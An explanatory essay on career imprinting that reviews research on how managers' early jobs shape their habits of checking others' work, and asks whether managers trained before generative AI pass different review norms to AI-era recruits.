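# Career Imprinting of Managers and the Transmission of Human Oversight Norms

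## What career imprinting is, and what counts as a habit of review

Career imprinting is the lasting effect of a person's first jobs on how they think and work. An accountant who spends three early years at a firm where senior staff return every file with questions in the margin may still write questions in margins twenty years later, at a company where nobody else does. Researchers in sociology and management use the idea to explain why people who started their careers at the same company, or in the same hard year, later manage in similar ways.

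Most of today's managers learned to check other people's work before generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request) reached their offices. They now decide how much of its output a person must review before anyone acts on it. If first jobs leave a lasting mark, these managers still hold an older standard of checking, and the recruits below them may be learning a different one.

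### From goslings to first jobs

The term "imprinting" comes from zoology. In the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, building on the work of his teacher Oskar Heinroth, described how newly hatched greylag geese follow the first conspicuous moving thing they meet. In nature that is their mother, but goslings that met Lorenz first followed him. He held that the attachment formed shortly after hatching and that nothing later could undo it.

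Later biologists qualified this account. The chapter *Imprinting and Attachment* argues that the receptive period ends through a particular kind of experience, as the bird becomes familiar with what it has met, rather than by itself. Growth may help to start the period. The analogy with office workers is loose, but if anything similar holds for people, a recruit stays open until some way of working has become familiar, and a workplace where nobody checks can become familiar as easily as one where everybody does.

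The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made a related argument about organisations in a 1965 handbook chapter. He claimed, as the Talking About Organizations podcast summarises it in *Social Structure & Organizations*, that the society in which a type of organisation first appears shapes its form, and that the form often persists despite efforts to change it. His example in *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010) is urban building. The system of specialised craftsmen, subcontractors and craft unions working under contract to a customer developed in European cities before the industrial revolution. It needed dense settlement, enforceable contracts, guild-like training outside the family and workers free to move between employers.

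Stinchcombe argues that the craft form survived both because it suits the problems of building and because tradition and vested interest protect it. Every later use of imprinting has the same ambiguity, since early influence isn't needed to explain a practice that survives because it still works.

From organisations the idea passed to individual careers. Monica Higgins of Harvard Business School, who traced biotechnology executives back to their early years at the healthcare company Baxter, defined it in an interview for Bridgespan's *Career Imprinting* (2016). People in an organisation, she said, acquire common skills and characteristics that belong to a time and a place. She sorts these under four headings:

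- capabilities, meaning skills
- connections, meaning networks and alliances
- confidence in particular ways of learning
- cognition, meaning assumptions about the best way to get work done

Checking other people's work falls under at least two of these categories. Spotting a wrong figure is a capability, and the belief that nobody should send out an unread report belongs to cognition.

Higgins also distinguishes an imprint from an organisation's culture. A healthy culture rests on norms that employees share and often stays consistent for a long time. An imprint comes from the experiences people had at the organisation during a particular period, so two people who left the same firm twenty years apart can carry different imprints. A strong culture strengthens imprinting, and Higgins thinks people pick up an imprint most readily when they are young and impressionable.

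### The definition, and two neighbouring ideas

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik brought this research together in a 2013 review, *Imprinting*. By their definition, an imprint forms during a brief sensitive period, when a person or organisation is unusually open to influence and takes on features that reflect its surroundings. Those features persist even when the surroundings change considerably.

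A period counts as sensitive if an experience leaves a larger mark then than it would at another time. In careers, these periods are usually thought to be transitions. In the interview *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, Tilcsik names the move from education into work and the move from one job to a very different one. Routines and habits loosen for a while, and the newcomer learns quickly before the patterns become fixed. People go on learning afterwards, he adds, but more slowly.

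Career imprinting can come from a firm's circumstances as well as from its people. Much of the research concerns mentors and peers, but Tilcsik's work concerns how well the firm is doing when someone joins. A recruit with an excellent mentor can still learn to avoid risk if the firm has a bad year. Similarly, the workload in a recruit's first year might shape their habits of review as much as any senior colleague does.

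Persistence is the hardest part of imprinting to show, because a person's surroundings have to change first. If a partner has read files carefully for twenty years at one audit firm, that is not evidence of an imprint, because the firm has demanded careful reading all along. A partner who moves to a company without that demand is a better test. Tilcsik said he next wanted to find out whether people carry their imprints to other organisations.

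Imprints can also fade as later experience accumulates, which is called imprint decay. A lasting imprint is not always an asset. Tilcsik uses the term imprint-environment fit for the match between formative experience and present demands. Caution learned in a lean year helps in the next lean year but leads managers to miss opportunities in a boom.

Path dependence is the first idea that people confuse with imprinting. Both explain the present by the past, but through different mechanisms. In a path-dependent process, an early event, sometimes a trivial or accidental one, starts a sequence in which each step makes it easier to continue in the same direction. Suppose a company adopts a two-signature form for payments and later builds its accounting software around the form. Twenty years later it still requires two signatures because replacing the software would cost too much. This is path dependence,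 and it can continue even if no employee believes in second signatures. Now suppose the finance director moves to a firm with different software and no such rule, and insists on a second signature anyway, though nothing there rewards her for it. Her insistence looks like an imprint because she learned the practice at her old firm and kept it after she left.

Imprinting also differs from a cohort effect. A cohort is a group of people who entered work in the same period, and a cohort effect is a difference between such groups that is due neither to their age nor to the date of measurement. Imprinting can produce a cohort effect, but so can other things. Members of a large cohort face more competition for promotion throughout their careers, whatever they learned in their first jobs. Employers may also have hired a different sort of person that year, which is selection rather than a change in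 anyone. Imprinting can also occur without a cohort effect, as when two people start work in the same month at firms with opposite habits. Age, date and cohort are hard to separate in real data, and studies of executives who began their careers in different eras have had to deal with this problem.

Researchers use the word "imprinting" loosely, which is a known weakness of the field. *What's Past Is Prologue* (2015), a systematic review of 119 imprinting studies, found that the idea had spread across many disciplines because it was intuitively appealing, while increasingly fragmented theory and evidence blurred what imprinting is and how it works. Anyone who claims that managers carry an imprint of careful checking therefore has to say what the habit consists of.

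### Three cases of review

Auditing has explicit rules for review. A junior auditor tests a sample of a client's invoices and records the tests and results in working papers, which a manager then reads. For audits of companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1201* requires the reviewer to evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The reviewer must finish before the firm issues its opinion on the accounts.

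Under a companion standard, PCAOB's *AS 1220*, a further reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgments by talking to its members and reading the documentation. From 15 December 2026, another companion standard, PCAOB's *AS 2101*, will also state that the partner in charge remains just as responsible when others help with supervision and review. Amendments in the Federal Register (2024) had already clarified the partner's duty to take due professional care over supervision and review.

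In some software teams, a developer submits a change to a program to a colleague, who reads the altered lines and can ask for corrections or reject the change. The change does not join the shared code until the colleague approves it.

The simplest example of review is a payment. A clerk prepares a transfer of £40,000 to a supplier, and the bank releases the money only after a second authorised person signs. Before signing, that person should compare the amount with the invoice and the account number with the one on file.

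In all three cases, someone other than the maker examines the work before it takes effect and can stop it. A review habit is one person's practice of examining work this way, with the ability and authority to reject it. Reading a report after it has gone to the client does not count, and neither does commenting on a draft that will go out regardless. An oversight norm is a workplace's shared expectation that someone will examine the work this way and that skipping the examination is a fault.

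A person's habit of review can differ from the norm in their office. Someone may check payments carefully before signing them where nobody minds unread payments, or sign them unread where everybody minds and not get caught. Newcomers meet the norm first. *Imprinting Interrupted?* (Bankins, Kalfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the socialisation of new employees as the imprinting of workplace norms and practices. It uses interviews with 30 people who started a new role during the pandemic to examine what happens when socialisation no longer takes place face to face.

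Generative AI complicates all three cases because a machine now does part of the work. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, points out that the software's output is easy to reuse, but that it is often uncertain whether the output is correct and who answers for it. On that view, the limit on useful work is often verification, and researchers need to look at who is responsible for checking and signing off on work in everyday practice.

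### Skill, disposition and expectation

To catch an error, a reviewer needs the skill to see it and the disposition to look for it. Usually a boss, a regulator or a court also expects the reviewer to look. Any of these can be present without the others.

Skill is knowledge of what sound work looks like and where it tends to go wrong. A manager who reviews audit papers needs a lot of it, because a neat file can record the wrong test. People usually acquire it by doing the work themselves. That is why *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior software developers, ends with the concern that heavy reliance on AI may undermine the verification skills needed to use it responsibly.

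Disposition is the tendency to check a file even when nothing seems wrong. The payment case separates disposition from ability, because anyone can compare two account numbers, yet people still sign without comparing them. Disposition also does not simply grow with experience. The same study reports that self-regulation, the developers' control over their own use of AI, does not appear to depend on tenure, though this finding comes from interviews and may not hold in larger samples. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a weak disposition to check work done by a machine.

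Skilled, well-intentioned reviewers can still miss errors when they have too much to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites a field report that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed them. The reviewers could in principle have looked up every reference, but Cao argues that the volume made this infeasible. The papers examined may not be typical of the conference.

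Cao's account of when people bother to check also shows what an expectation does. The model concerns evaluators who must decide whether to inspect a piece of work closely enough to tell if sustained human learning went into it. Inspection is worthwhile roughly when

g · Δq ≥ c_v

where g is how reliably inspection separates the better work from the worse (0 for not at all, 1 for perfectly), Δq is what the difference is worth, and c_v is the cost of inspecting one item. Ordinary review for errors follows much the same logic. Take invented figures: an inspection with a reliability of 0.5, a difference worth £100, and a cost of £60. The gain is £50, so a reviewer who counts only money skips the check. If a penalty for letting bad work through raises the stakes to £200, the gain becomes £100 and the same reviewer looks. Cao finds this pattern in legal practice, where courts have sanctioned attorneys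 for filing citations that an AI invented, and attorneys now check AI-written briefs before filing them.

An expectation backed by a penalty can therefore make people check even if they have no inclination to. It also makes it hard to tell who has the inclination, since everyone in the firm behaves alike until the penalty is removed. A manager who changes employers keeps her skill and disposition, but the expectation stays at the old firm, and she has to build it again among people who may not see the point of checking.

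### Managers from before AI, and the cohort after

A pre-AI manager is someone whose first jobs came before generative AI came into general use, in about 2023. The AI-native cohort consists of people who did their first jobs with generative AI, from about 2023 on. Neither label describes how much or how well someone uses the tools now.

The date is approximate because firms adopted generative AI at different speeds. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI for Organizational Selection and Socialization* counts from the technology's public release in 2022, but a trainee who joined in 2024 under an employer that blocked it had something close to a pre-AI start. The date also depends on whether education counts. Kristi Girdharry, who directs the writing centre at Babson College in the United States, reserves the phrase "AI-native" for the class of 2026, the first to go through all of college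 in the era of generative AI. In *The Class of ChatGPT*, she draws on more than 140 interviews with Babson undergraduates, whom she and a colleague met once a semester. On her account, the students learned much of what they knew about AI from internships and early work, so in a sense their first job began before graduation. One student's manager had a performance-review question on whether interns were "very advanced in using AI".

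People who were already working when the tools arrived are also hard to classify. Someone who started in 2021 had perhaps two years of older practice first. If moving into a very different job reopens a person to influence, as Tilcsik suggests, a lawyer who retrained as a programmer in 2024 may carry imprints from both periods. A study that divides the workforce at 2023 will put some people in the wrong group, which would tend to make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

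### The argument in four links

The claim that managers' early careers matter for human oversight of AI is a chain of four separate claims.

1. Formation: first jobs form review habits. People who start out where seniors check everything become people who check.
2. Persistence: the habits last. Managers who acquired them before generative AI keep them after changing employers, gaining rank and starting to receive work that a machine produced.
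3. Transmission: managers pass the habits on. Through what they ask for, correct and reward, they turn a personal practice into an expectation their staff share, and the staff take it with them when they leave.
4. Replacement: new cohorts form differently. People whose first jobs include generative AI acquire other habits of review, and as the older managers retire, the newer habits take over.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Early jobs might strongly shape review habits, but the habits might fade within a few years of changing employers. Managers might keep their habits throughout their careers without passing them on, because staff respond more to deadlines and software settings than to a boss's example. And the AI-native cohort might check as much as its predecessors did, having learned to do so from managers who insisted on it or from an embarrassing early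 mistake.

Replacement could also happen through skill alone. Cao argues that if AI takes over entry-level tasks, recruits may get less of the experience that builds senior judgment, even while firms still screen the final output. They could then be as willing to review work as any pre-AI manager, and held to just as strict an expectation, but less able to see what is wrong.

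## How a first employer shapes a manager, and what alumni take with them

Formation, the first link in the argument, begins while a recruit doesn't yet know what good work looks like in the new office. A trainee auditor's first task, for example, might be to test forty of a client's invoices. She learned the accounting rules at university, but she doesn't know whether to ring the client about a missing delivery note, how much to write down, or whether her manager will read all forty tests or glance at the first five.

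A new audit trainee watches which files come back with questions and which go straight through, what the second-year trainees still do when a deadline is close, and how the manager talks about a colleague who missed something. Within a few months she has a way of testing invoices that works in that office, and she no longer thinks about most of it. Researchers who study career imprinting try to find out how much of this she would take to another firm.

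### How the habits of an office become a person's own

Unlike settled colleagues, newcomers are uncertain and so have reason to look for guidance, most of which comes from other people. Tilcsik points to research by Bill McEvily and co-authors, which found that young lawyers' early connection to someone with a lot of practical knowledge could affect how they practised and managed much later. It also affected how quickly they could grow their firms once they became partners.

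Luck partly determines whom a newcomer gets to watch. In the doctoral dissertation *Remembrance of Things Past*, Tilcsik (2012) drew attention to a newcomer's first position in the organisation's network of working relationships. Two trainees may have the same official mentor, but if one also passes files between the audit and tax teams, she sees two ways of checking work instead of one.

The newcomer then adopts what she sees. Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, distinguish the norms she picks up, which belong to the group's culture, from schemas and scripts, which are habits of thought she builds by repeating a task. A script can run without reflection. A trainee who has compared two hundred invoices with two hundred delivery notes has a script for it. She may also have learned that her office looks down on people who skip the comparison, which is a norm. Both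 lead her to make the comparison, but if she moves to an office where nobody minds her skipping it, only the script is sure to go with her.

Higgins told Bridgespan that an organisation creates a strong imprint when it takes in many people and gives them similar jobs and experiences, because they reinforce one another. Thirty trainees who all have their files sent back will soon regard this as normal, whereas a lone recruit might put it down to one fussy manager.

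On the usual account, the newcomer then becomes less receptive, because she is less uncertain and follows the script without noticing the choice she once had to make. This is the least secure step in the sequence. To show that early career is a sensitive period, a researcher has to compare the effects of the same experience early and late in a career. Evidence that a first employer still matters ten years later isn't enough, because it would also appear if people stayed equally open throughout their careers and each experience added to the last.

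The difference matters for managers who trained before AI. If people stay equally open throughout their careers, a fifty-year-old manager learns new habits from AI tools about as fast as a trainee does, and her first employer is one influence among many.

### Higgins and the Baxter alumni

Higgins's *Career Imprints: Creating Leaders Across an Industry* (2005) brought the idea to careers. According to the publisher's description at the bookseller Powell's, the research covered 800 biotechnology companies and 3,200 of the industry's executives. A disproportionate number of those executives had come from Baxter. Many of the Baxter alumni joined biotechnology when the industry was barely established and became some of its main figures. The book follows some of these "Baxter Boys" through their careers.

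Her explanation has three parts: place, people and paths. Each has its own chapter, according to the contents page in the USI Library catalogue. Place covers what makes a company likely to leave imprints, and people covers who is susceptible to them. Paths covers the sequence of jobs the company gave its staff and the imprint that resulted.

Baxter's career path seems to have been what made it unusual. According to getAbstract, which sells summaries of business books, Baxter regularly gave young and relatively inexperienced employees extraordinary responsibility without warning. The summary describes the company as an ideal training ground for innovative thinkers and risk-takers. Higgins calls the result an entrepreneurial imprint.

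Higgins's four dimensions help separate what such a person might carry away. Someone who ran a business unit at 28 has capabilities that most people that age lack, connections to others who went through the same thing, and confidence that he can learn an unfamiliar job by doing it. His cognition, in Higgins's sense, might include the assumption that a company should give people big decisions before they feel ready. But a young manager with a large job and no close supervision gets plenty of practice at deciding, and perhaps rather little at reviewing other people's work or having a senior colleague review his. Higgins didn't study review, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that a strong early imprint makes a manager careful.

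Higgins also compared Baxter with three other healthcare companies, Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott. If alumni of all four had turned out alike, the industry or the period would explain Baxter's alumni as well as anything Baxter did. Higgins argues that organisations in the same industry can produce different imprints, and that researchers identify an imprint from people's work experiences at the organisation. On that reasoning, Abbott's alumni differed from Baxter's because Abbott gave its people different work. It would follow that two audit firms applying the same professional standards to similar clients could produce reviewers who differ in strictness.

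### What a study of successful alumni cannot show

Higgins began with people who had reached the top of biotechnology companies and looked back at their careers, which is a sensible way to notice a pattern but a poor way to learn its cause.

The main difficulty is that the 3,200 executives don't include Baxter managers who failed in biotechnology, moved to other industries, or never left the company. Counting the executives gives the share of leaders who came from Baxter, but judging Baxter's influence requires the share of Baxter managers who became leaders. As an invented example, suppose that 320 of the executives had worked at Baxter and 160 at Abbott. If 8,000 managers left Baxter over the period and 4,000 left Abbott, then 4% of the leavers from each company became biotechnology executives, even though Baxter produced twice as many.

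Even if the rates did differ, the reason might be that Baxter hired ambitious people who would have done well anywhere. Connections alone, without the other three dimensions, could also explain the difference. If a former Baxter manager runs a young company and needs a head of sales, he may call someone he knew at Baxter. The number of Baxter alumni in the industry would then grow even if none of them thought or worked in a distinctive way. Higgins counts connections as part of an imprint, so this would not contradict her. But it would matter a good deal to anyone hoping to use her study as evidence about habits, because having contacts doesn't make a manager read reports more carefully.

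There is a further problem with what people do after they leave. Higgins told Bridgespan that some people go on to choose jobs that reinforce what they already have and know, while others deliberately seek out places where they can take on a new imprint. A careful reviewer who leaves one strict firm for another, because she likes working that way, is no better a test of persistence than one who never moved. (The choice may itself be an effect of the first job, which makes the two very hard to pull apart.)

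### Telling influence from selection

Scientists and their advisers offer a better test. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, found that young academic scientists took on their advisers' attitude to patenting discoveries. Taken alone, that result has the same weakness as Higgins's, because students who already want to make money from science may look for advisers who want the same.

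Their answer is "partially deliberate matching". People who pair up for some purpose usually choose each other on the few points that matter for it and accept the rest. A student choosing a laboratory cares about the research topic, the adviser's standing and perhaps the city. She is unlikely to ask about patents, so she ends up with an adviser whose attitude to patenting she didn't choose. If she later patents as her adviser did, her prior taste for patenting is a weak explanation, since it played little part in the match.

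Two hypothetical students want to work on the same family of proteins. One joins a laboratory whose head has filed several patents, and the other joins one whose head has filed none. Ten years later the first student has patents and the second doesn't. The laboratory's influence is the most likely explanation, because the students work on the same topic and neither asked about patents before choosing a laboratory.

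The word "partially" leaves room for doubt. Some topics produce more patentable discoveries than others, so a student who picks a topic may unknowingly pick an adviser who patents, and would have patented without the adviser's example. Researchers therefore have to compare students whose advisers work on similar topics. Advisers also choose their students, and a professor with a company on the side may prefer applicants who seem enterprising, even if the applicants know nothing about the company. The method removes selection only on traits that neither side considered.

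The same reasoning applies fairly well to review. Recruits choose an accounting firm for its name, salary and city, and a firm known for rigour may well attract rigorous people. Few know anything about the manager who will read their first files. Comparing recruits who worked under strict and lenient managers in the same office would therefore give better evidence of influence than comparing strict and lenient firms.

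In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang ran a field experiment in an entrepreneurship class. They randomly assigned each student a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur, so the results can't be explained by students and mentors choosing each other. They measured the students before and after and followed them over time. Students whose mentors were entrepreneurs were more likely to take up entrepreneurial careers, and the effect was larger among those whose parents weren't entrepreneurs.

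The result for parents fits the account of uncertainty. A student who grew up with a family business has already seen how such a life works, so she has less to learn from the first mentor she meets than a student without that background. By the same reasoning, a recruit's first reviewer ought to matter most to people who have never had their work seriously checked. The experiment shows that an assigned mentor can change a choice of career, but that is a large, conscious decision. The effect may not extend to small acts such as checking an account number before signing, which people do on a busy afternoon without much thought.

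### Hired in a lean year or a boom

A mentor's influence can't explain everything about a first job, since the same mentor gives recruits a different experience in a good year than in a bad one. In *Imprint-environment Fit and Performance*, Tilcsik (2014) followed professionals in two information technology services firms over time and conducted interviews to learn how a firm's economic situation when it hired people affected their later performance. These firms suit the question because they work project by project, and the work changes with the number of clients and what those clients can pay for.

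Tilcsik found that, on average, recruits performed best later if they had joined when the firm was doing neither extremely well nor extremely badly. This is surprising because most people would expect recruits to benefit from joining in good times, when there is interesting work and money for training.

His explanation is imprint-environment fit. Recruits hired in a boom or in lean times learn skills and routines suited to those conditions. Because such extremes are rare, these recruits spend most of their later careers in conditions they didn't train for.

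A little algebra makes the argument clearer. (The formula is an illustration and not Tilcsik's own model.) Put the firm's fortunes on a scale from −2 for a very lean year to +2 for a boom. Let s be the conditions when a person started and r the conditions in a later year, and suppose that poor fit costs her

loss = k · (r − s)²

where k is a positive number that sets how much misfit matters. If later conditions have the average m and the variance v, her average loss over those years is

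average loss = k · [(m − s)² + v]

The v term applies to everyone, because the firm's fortunes vary no matter who works there. The other term is smallest for someone who started in average conditions and grows quickly as starting conditions become more extreme in either direction.

If k is 1 and the five later years are 0, 0, +1, −1 and 0, a person who joined in an ordinary year (s = 0) has an average loss of 0.4, and a person who joined in a boom (s = +2) has an average loss of 4.4. If the boom instead comes back and stays, with later years of +2, +2, +1, +2 and +2, the boom-time recruit's average loss is only 0.2 and the ordinary recruit's is 3.4. The value of the same imprint therefore depends on the years that follow.

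Selection is a problem here too, but a smaller one. Firms can be choosy when they hire few people in a lean year, and may take nearly anyone when they are desperate for staff in a boom. That would make lean-year recruits better from the start, so performance would fall steadily as conditions at hiring improved, without producing a hump. General ability also cannot easily explain why a person does better in years that resemble her first one, because it changes little from year to year.

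Because Tilcsik followed people within two firms, his study can't settle whether an imprint survives a change of employer. A habit may also persist even when it no longer suits the work. A manager who learned to read every page in a quiet year, when there were few pages, might keep doing so in a boom, miss her deadlines, and be rated a poor performer. Tilcsik measured job performance, which gives no direct information about how thoroughly people checked anyone's work.

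### When the old firm's habits become a burden

Dokko and colleagues studied people who had changed employers, using records from the two call centres of a large American property and casualty insurer they call InsurCo. They collected the application forms and résumés of everyone who had applied since the centres opened and coded more than 7,200 entries of work history by industry and occupation. After setting aside incomplete records, they had 771 applicants, of whom InsurCo had hired 197. Nearly all of those hired were claims adjusters, who investigate claims and settle what the company will pay.

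InsurCo, an insurer, hired adjusters from competitors in the hope that they could start work at once, but its managers were disappointed. One told the researchers that people were "weighed down by the baggage they bring", and that recruits from other insurers did worst.

In one story, an adjuster who had come from another insurance company took a customer's complaint about a late appraiser and gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. That may have been perfectly good service at his old firm, but his new manager thought he should have rung the appraiser himself and told him off. Dokko and colleagues offer a second example, of an adjuster who has learned to haggle with customers over settlements and then joins a company that charges high prices and competes on service, where haggling is the wrong thing to do. Psychologists call this kind of mistake negative transfer, meaning that a person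 applies an old skill to a situation that looks the same but differs underneath.

Experience gives people both skill and baggage, so the researchers had to separate the two to measure the baggage. They could do this because InsurCo rated its staff in two ways. Once a year, supervisors and personnel managers assessed each employee on eleven areas of competence, such as investigation and teamwork, to guide training. A separate annual review scored overall performance from 1 to 6 and determined pay rises. The researchers used the competence ratings to measure skill. Because InsurCo hired only some applicants, they also corrected for selection by first estimating each applicant's chance of getting the job, using local unemployment among other things. They assumed that local unemployment affects whom a firm hires but not how well a person then works.

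The estimates for earlier experience in the same occupation came out as follows.

| What the researchers tried to explain | Did they hold skill constant? | Estimate for earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Rated skill | Not applicable | +0.06 |
| Rated performance | No | −0.03, too close to zero to count |
| Rated performance | Yes | −0.06 |

Experience raised skill, and skill strongly raised performance. But between two adjusters of equal skill, the one with more experience elsewhere got the worse review. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which may explain why earlier studies of experience and performance had found such mixed results. Dokko and colleagues' own estimate without skill in the equation is slightly negative and can't be distinguished from zero, so it doesn't support their claim that related experience has a substantially positive net effect through skill.

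The burden is also small. The researchers measured experience on a logarithmic scale, so an adjuster with five years in the occupation would score about 0.14 points lower on the six-point scale than an equally skilled one with six months, compared with a typical variation between employees of about 0.66 points.

The tests didn't support three rival explanations. The number of earlier jobs made no difference to the estimate, as it should have if people who change jobs often are poor workers. Experience in unrelated occupations didn't hurt performance, as it should have if long experience of any sort wore people down. The estimate also stayed negative after the researchers controlled for unusually high pay, to account for the possibility that managers expect more of experienced people and rate them more harshly.

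The performance penalty from earlier experience showed no sign of shrinking the longer people stayed at InsurCo, although Dokko and colleagues had expected it to fade as the new firm's ways replaced the old. Earlier experience did become less important for skill, and it hardly mattered among long-serving staff. The researchers suggest that skill may develop naturally with time in a job, whereas habits and routines may need somebody to address them directly.

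This is the closest thing here to evidence that people carry old ways of working into a new firm and keep them, but it's indirect. The researchers inferred habits from the part of the performance rating that skill and the other measures didn't explain, which could also reflect anything else that goes with experience. They also compared people who had been at InsurCo for different lengths of time instead of tracking whether each person's habits changed, and those who stayed longest may differ from those who left.

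Two further checks support their reading. The researchers asked supervisors to rate each employee's adaptability from 1 to 5. Their estimates imply a penalty for experience of about −0.15 for an employee with the lowest score and none for one with the highest. The penalty was also smaller for employees who said they fitted in well with InsurCo's culture, although that analysis included only 104 people. One would expect this pattern if old habits are the problem, since adaptable people drop them and people who fit in never had very different ones.

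Whether a habit counts as a burden depends on who is judging, and at InsurCo the company judged. If an adjuster from a cautious insurer insists on a second look at every large claim, and her new employer wants claims settled quickly, her rating will suffer and her caution will count as baggage in the data, whether or not the second look saves the company money. This is awkward for human oversight, because the habits that most irritate a new employer may include some worth having, and a firm that rates people on speed has an incentive to train them out.

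The InsurCo employees weren't fresh from their first jobs, either. They were 37 on average and had held about five jobs before, and the study counted relevant experience from any earlier employer. It therefore concerns what people bring from one firm to another, whatever age they learned it. They also weren't managers. Dokko and colleagues think that old habits may hurt managers and members of established professions less because they have more control over their surroundings. An adjuster who likes haggling has to stop or accept poor reviews, while a department head who believes in second signatures can require them and make her staff adapt.

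### Chief executives from General Electric

General Electric, the American industrial group, was for decades the best-known training ground for chief executives. In *Are Leaders Portable?* (2006), Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria studied twenty General Electric executives who left to run other companies. All had been through the same management training, but not all succeeded. Results for shareholders were better when the new company needed the kind of strategy the executive knew, such as cutting costs or pursuing growth.

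Fit evidently matters even to people who can change their surroundings. An executive who has spent a career cutting costs can cut them almost anywhere, and may do so at a company whose problem is low sales.

The study covers only twenty executives, and a company's share price depends on much besides its chief executive. Boards had also chosen these executives, presumably for qualities they associated with General Electric. Most had spent long careers there, so we can't separate what they learned as trainees from what they learned as division heads. The study is still evidence against the idea that a famous employer makes its people good managers wherever they go. If the same is true of review habits, a board that hires a chief executive from a famously rigorous company can't assume that the rigour will suit its own business.

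### The first managerial post

Almost everything so far concerns joining a firm. Tilcsik's description of sensitive periods also covers moving from one job to a very different one, and for many people the first promotion into management is the biggest such move they make. *Change Agents with a Past* (*Work and Occupations*, 2025) treats that promotion as the formative moment. It examines how the first management experiences of women who became top executives shape their later effect on gender equality in the workplace. It combines career imprinting with research on change agents, people who set out to alter how an organisation works.

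The moment when someone first manages others probably matters for review in particular, because a review habit, as defined earlier, requires the ability and the authority to reject someone's work. A trainee auditor has no such authority. In her first job she learns what it's like to have a manager read her files, what that manager notices, and how to spot a wrong figure. She begins to review other people's work only when she has people under her. Then she has to decide how closely to read, what to send back and how much annoyance to put up with, and she is as unsure as she was on her first day. She may copy the manager who once read her files or look at what the other new managers are doing.

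On this view, a first job teaches people the skill and gives them an example of how review is done, but their first managerial post determines whether they make a practice of it. Someone could learn under a strict reviewer, get promoted in an office where managers sign everything unread, and pick up the habit of signing without reading.

The evidence suggests that people's earlier work still matters after they become managers. Chattopadhyay, Won and Bidwell (2026), in *Dynamic Demands Versus Durable Skills*, matched patent records with LinkedIn profiles to follow the careers of scientists in pharmaceutical companies. They counted scientists as specialised if their patent applications covered a narrow range of technologies. While doing scientific work, specialised scientists were promoted faster than colleagues who had worked more broadly, but they rose more slowly once they became managers.

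Their explanation is that science and management demand different things. Science now requires so much prior knowledge that a person gets further by concentrating on one field. A manager coordinates people, and she does it better if she shares some knowledge with each of them and has contacts in several fields. Companies tend to promote people for how well they do their present job, which is a poor guide to how well they'll do the next one. So the scientists who reach management quickest may be the least prepared for it.

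The specialists broadened their work after promotion, which suggests that the new post opened them to change to some degree. It wasn't enough, as the range of technologies they had worked on as scientists still affected their promotions. But people who like moving between fields may also like dealing with many colleagues, so temperament may explain both the broad patents and the success in management. Breadth of scientific knowledge also takes years to build, whereas a new manager can start reading reports more carefully right away if given a reason to.

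Any comparison of pre-AI and post-AI managers should therefore include the date of each manager's first promotion to management. Someone who joined an accounting firm in 2018 and first ran a team in 2024 learned to have her work checked when people wrote all of it, but learned to check other people's work when software wrote some of it. Under the definition used here, she is a pre-AI manager. If her first job has more influence on how she reviews, she should review like colleagues ten years older, but if her first managerial post does, she should review more like her trainees will once they become managers.

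## Executives formed in particular eras

A claim about pre-AI managers covers a generation and thousands of employers, so studies of Baxter's alumni or InsurCo's recruits can't fully support it. Economists and sociologists have looked for generational marks mostly among chief executives, because large American companies publish annual accounts that show whether borrowing or spending changed after a new chief executive took over. No company publishes how closely its managers read their staff's work, and the closest thing these studies measure is caution with money, which is a loose substitute for close reading.

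### Why an era's mark is hard to isolate

Suppose researchers survey office workers in 2026 and find that 25-year-olds check 60% of the documents their colleagues send them, while 55-year-olds check 70%. One explanation is that people check more as they gain experience and learn from their mistakes, in which case today's 25-year-olds will be just as careful by 2056. The other is that the older group was trained to check more in the 1990s and kept the habit, whereas the younger group was not trained to check as much and will check no more at 55 than it does now.

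The survey fits both explanations equally well. A person's cohort, in the sense of her birth year, equals the year of the survey minus her age. (Birth year can stand in for the year she started work, since the gap between the two is roughly the same for most people.) Write y for the share of documents she checks, a for her age and p for the year of the survey, and suppose that each effect follows a straight line:

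y = αa + βp + γ(p − a)

Here α is what a year of ageing adds, β is what each passing calendar year adds for everybody, and γ is what being born a year later adds. Collecting terms gives

y = (α − γ)a + (β + γ)p

Researchers who know everyone's age and the date can therefore recover α − γ and β + γ, but not α, β or γ separately. In the 2026 survey the date is the same for everyone, and scores are 10 points higher among people thirty years older, so α − γ = 1/3. Either experience alone (α = 1/3, γ = 0) or training alone (α = 0, γ = −1/3) would produce this result.

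A second survey helps less than one might hope. Suppose the researchers return in 2036 and find the same figures at every age, which means that β + γ = 0. At least three accounts still fit:

| Account | Ageing (α) | Calendar year (β) | Later birth (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience makes people check | +1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Older cohorts learned to check, and everyone is slowly getting more careful | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
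| Younger cohorts learned to check better, but everyone is slowly getting less careful | +2/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |

On the third account, recent recruits have had better training than their elders, and the older workers check more only because experience has such a large effect. So even the direction of the cohort effect is uncertain. Following the same people from 2026 to 2036 wouldn't settle this either, because each of them would gain 10(α + β), which is 3.3 points on all three accounts. Surveys that compare ranks and ages on AI have this problem.

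Recessions help separate the effect of starting a career in a particular era from steady trends, because they affect some cohorts but not adjacent ones. The American economy was in recession through 1974 and into 1975, so researchers can compare people who turned 24 in those two years with people who turned 24 in 1973 or 1976. Both pairs of cohorts have the same average birth year, so any effect that grows steadily with age, calendar time or birth year is the same on average for both and cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Suppose that in a later survey the 1973 group checks 72% of documents and the 1976 group 71%, an average of 71.5%. If the 1974 and 1975 groups average 74.5%, no steady trend can explain the extra 3 points, though something else specific to those two years could.

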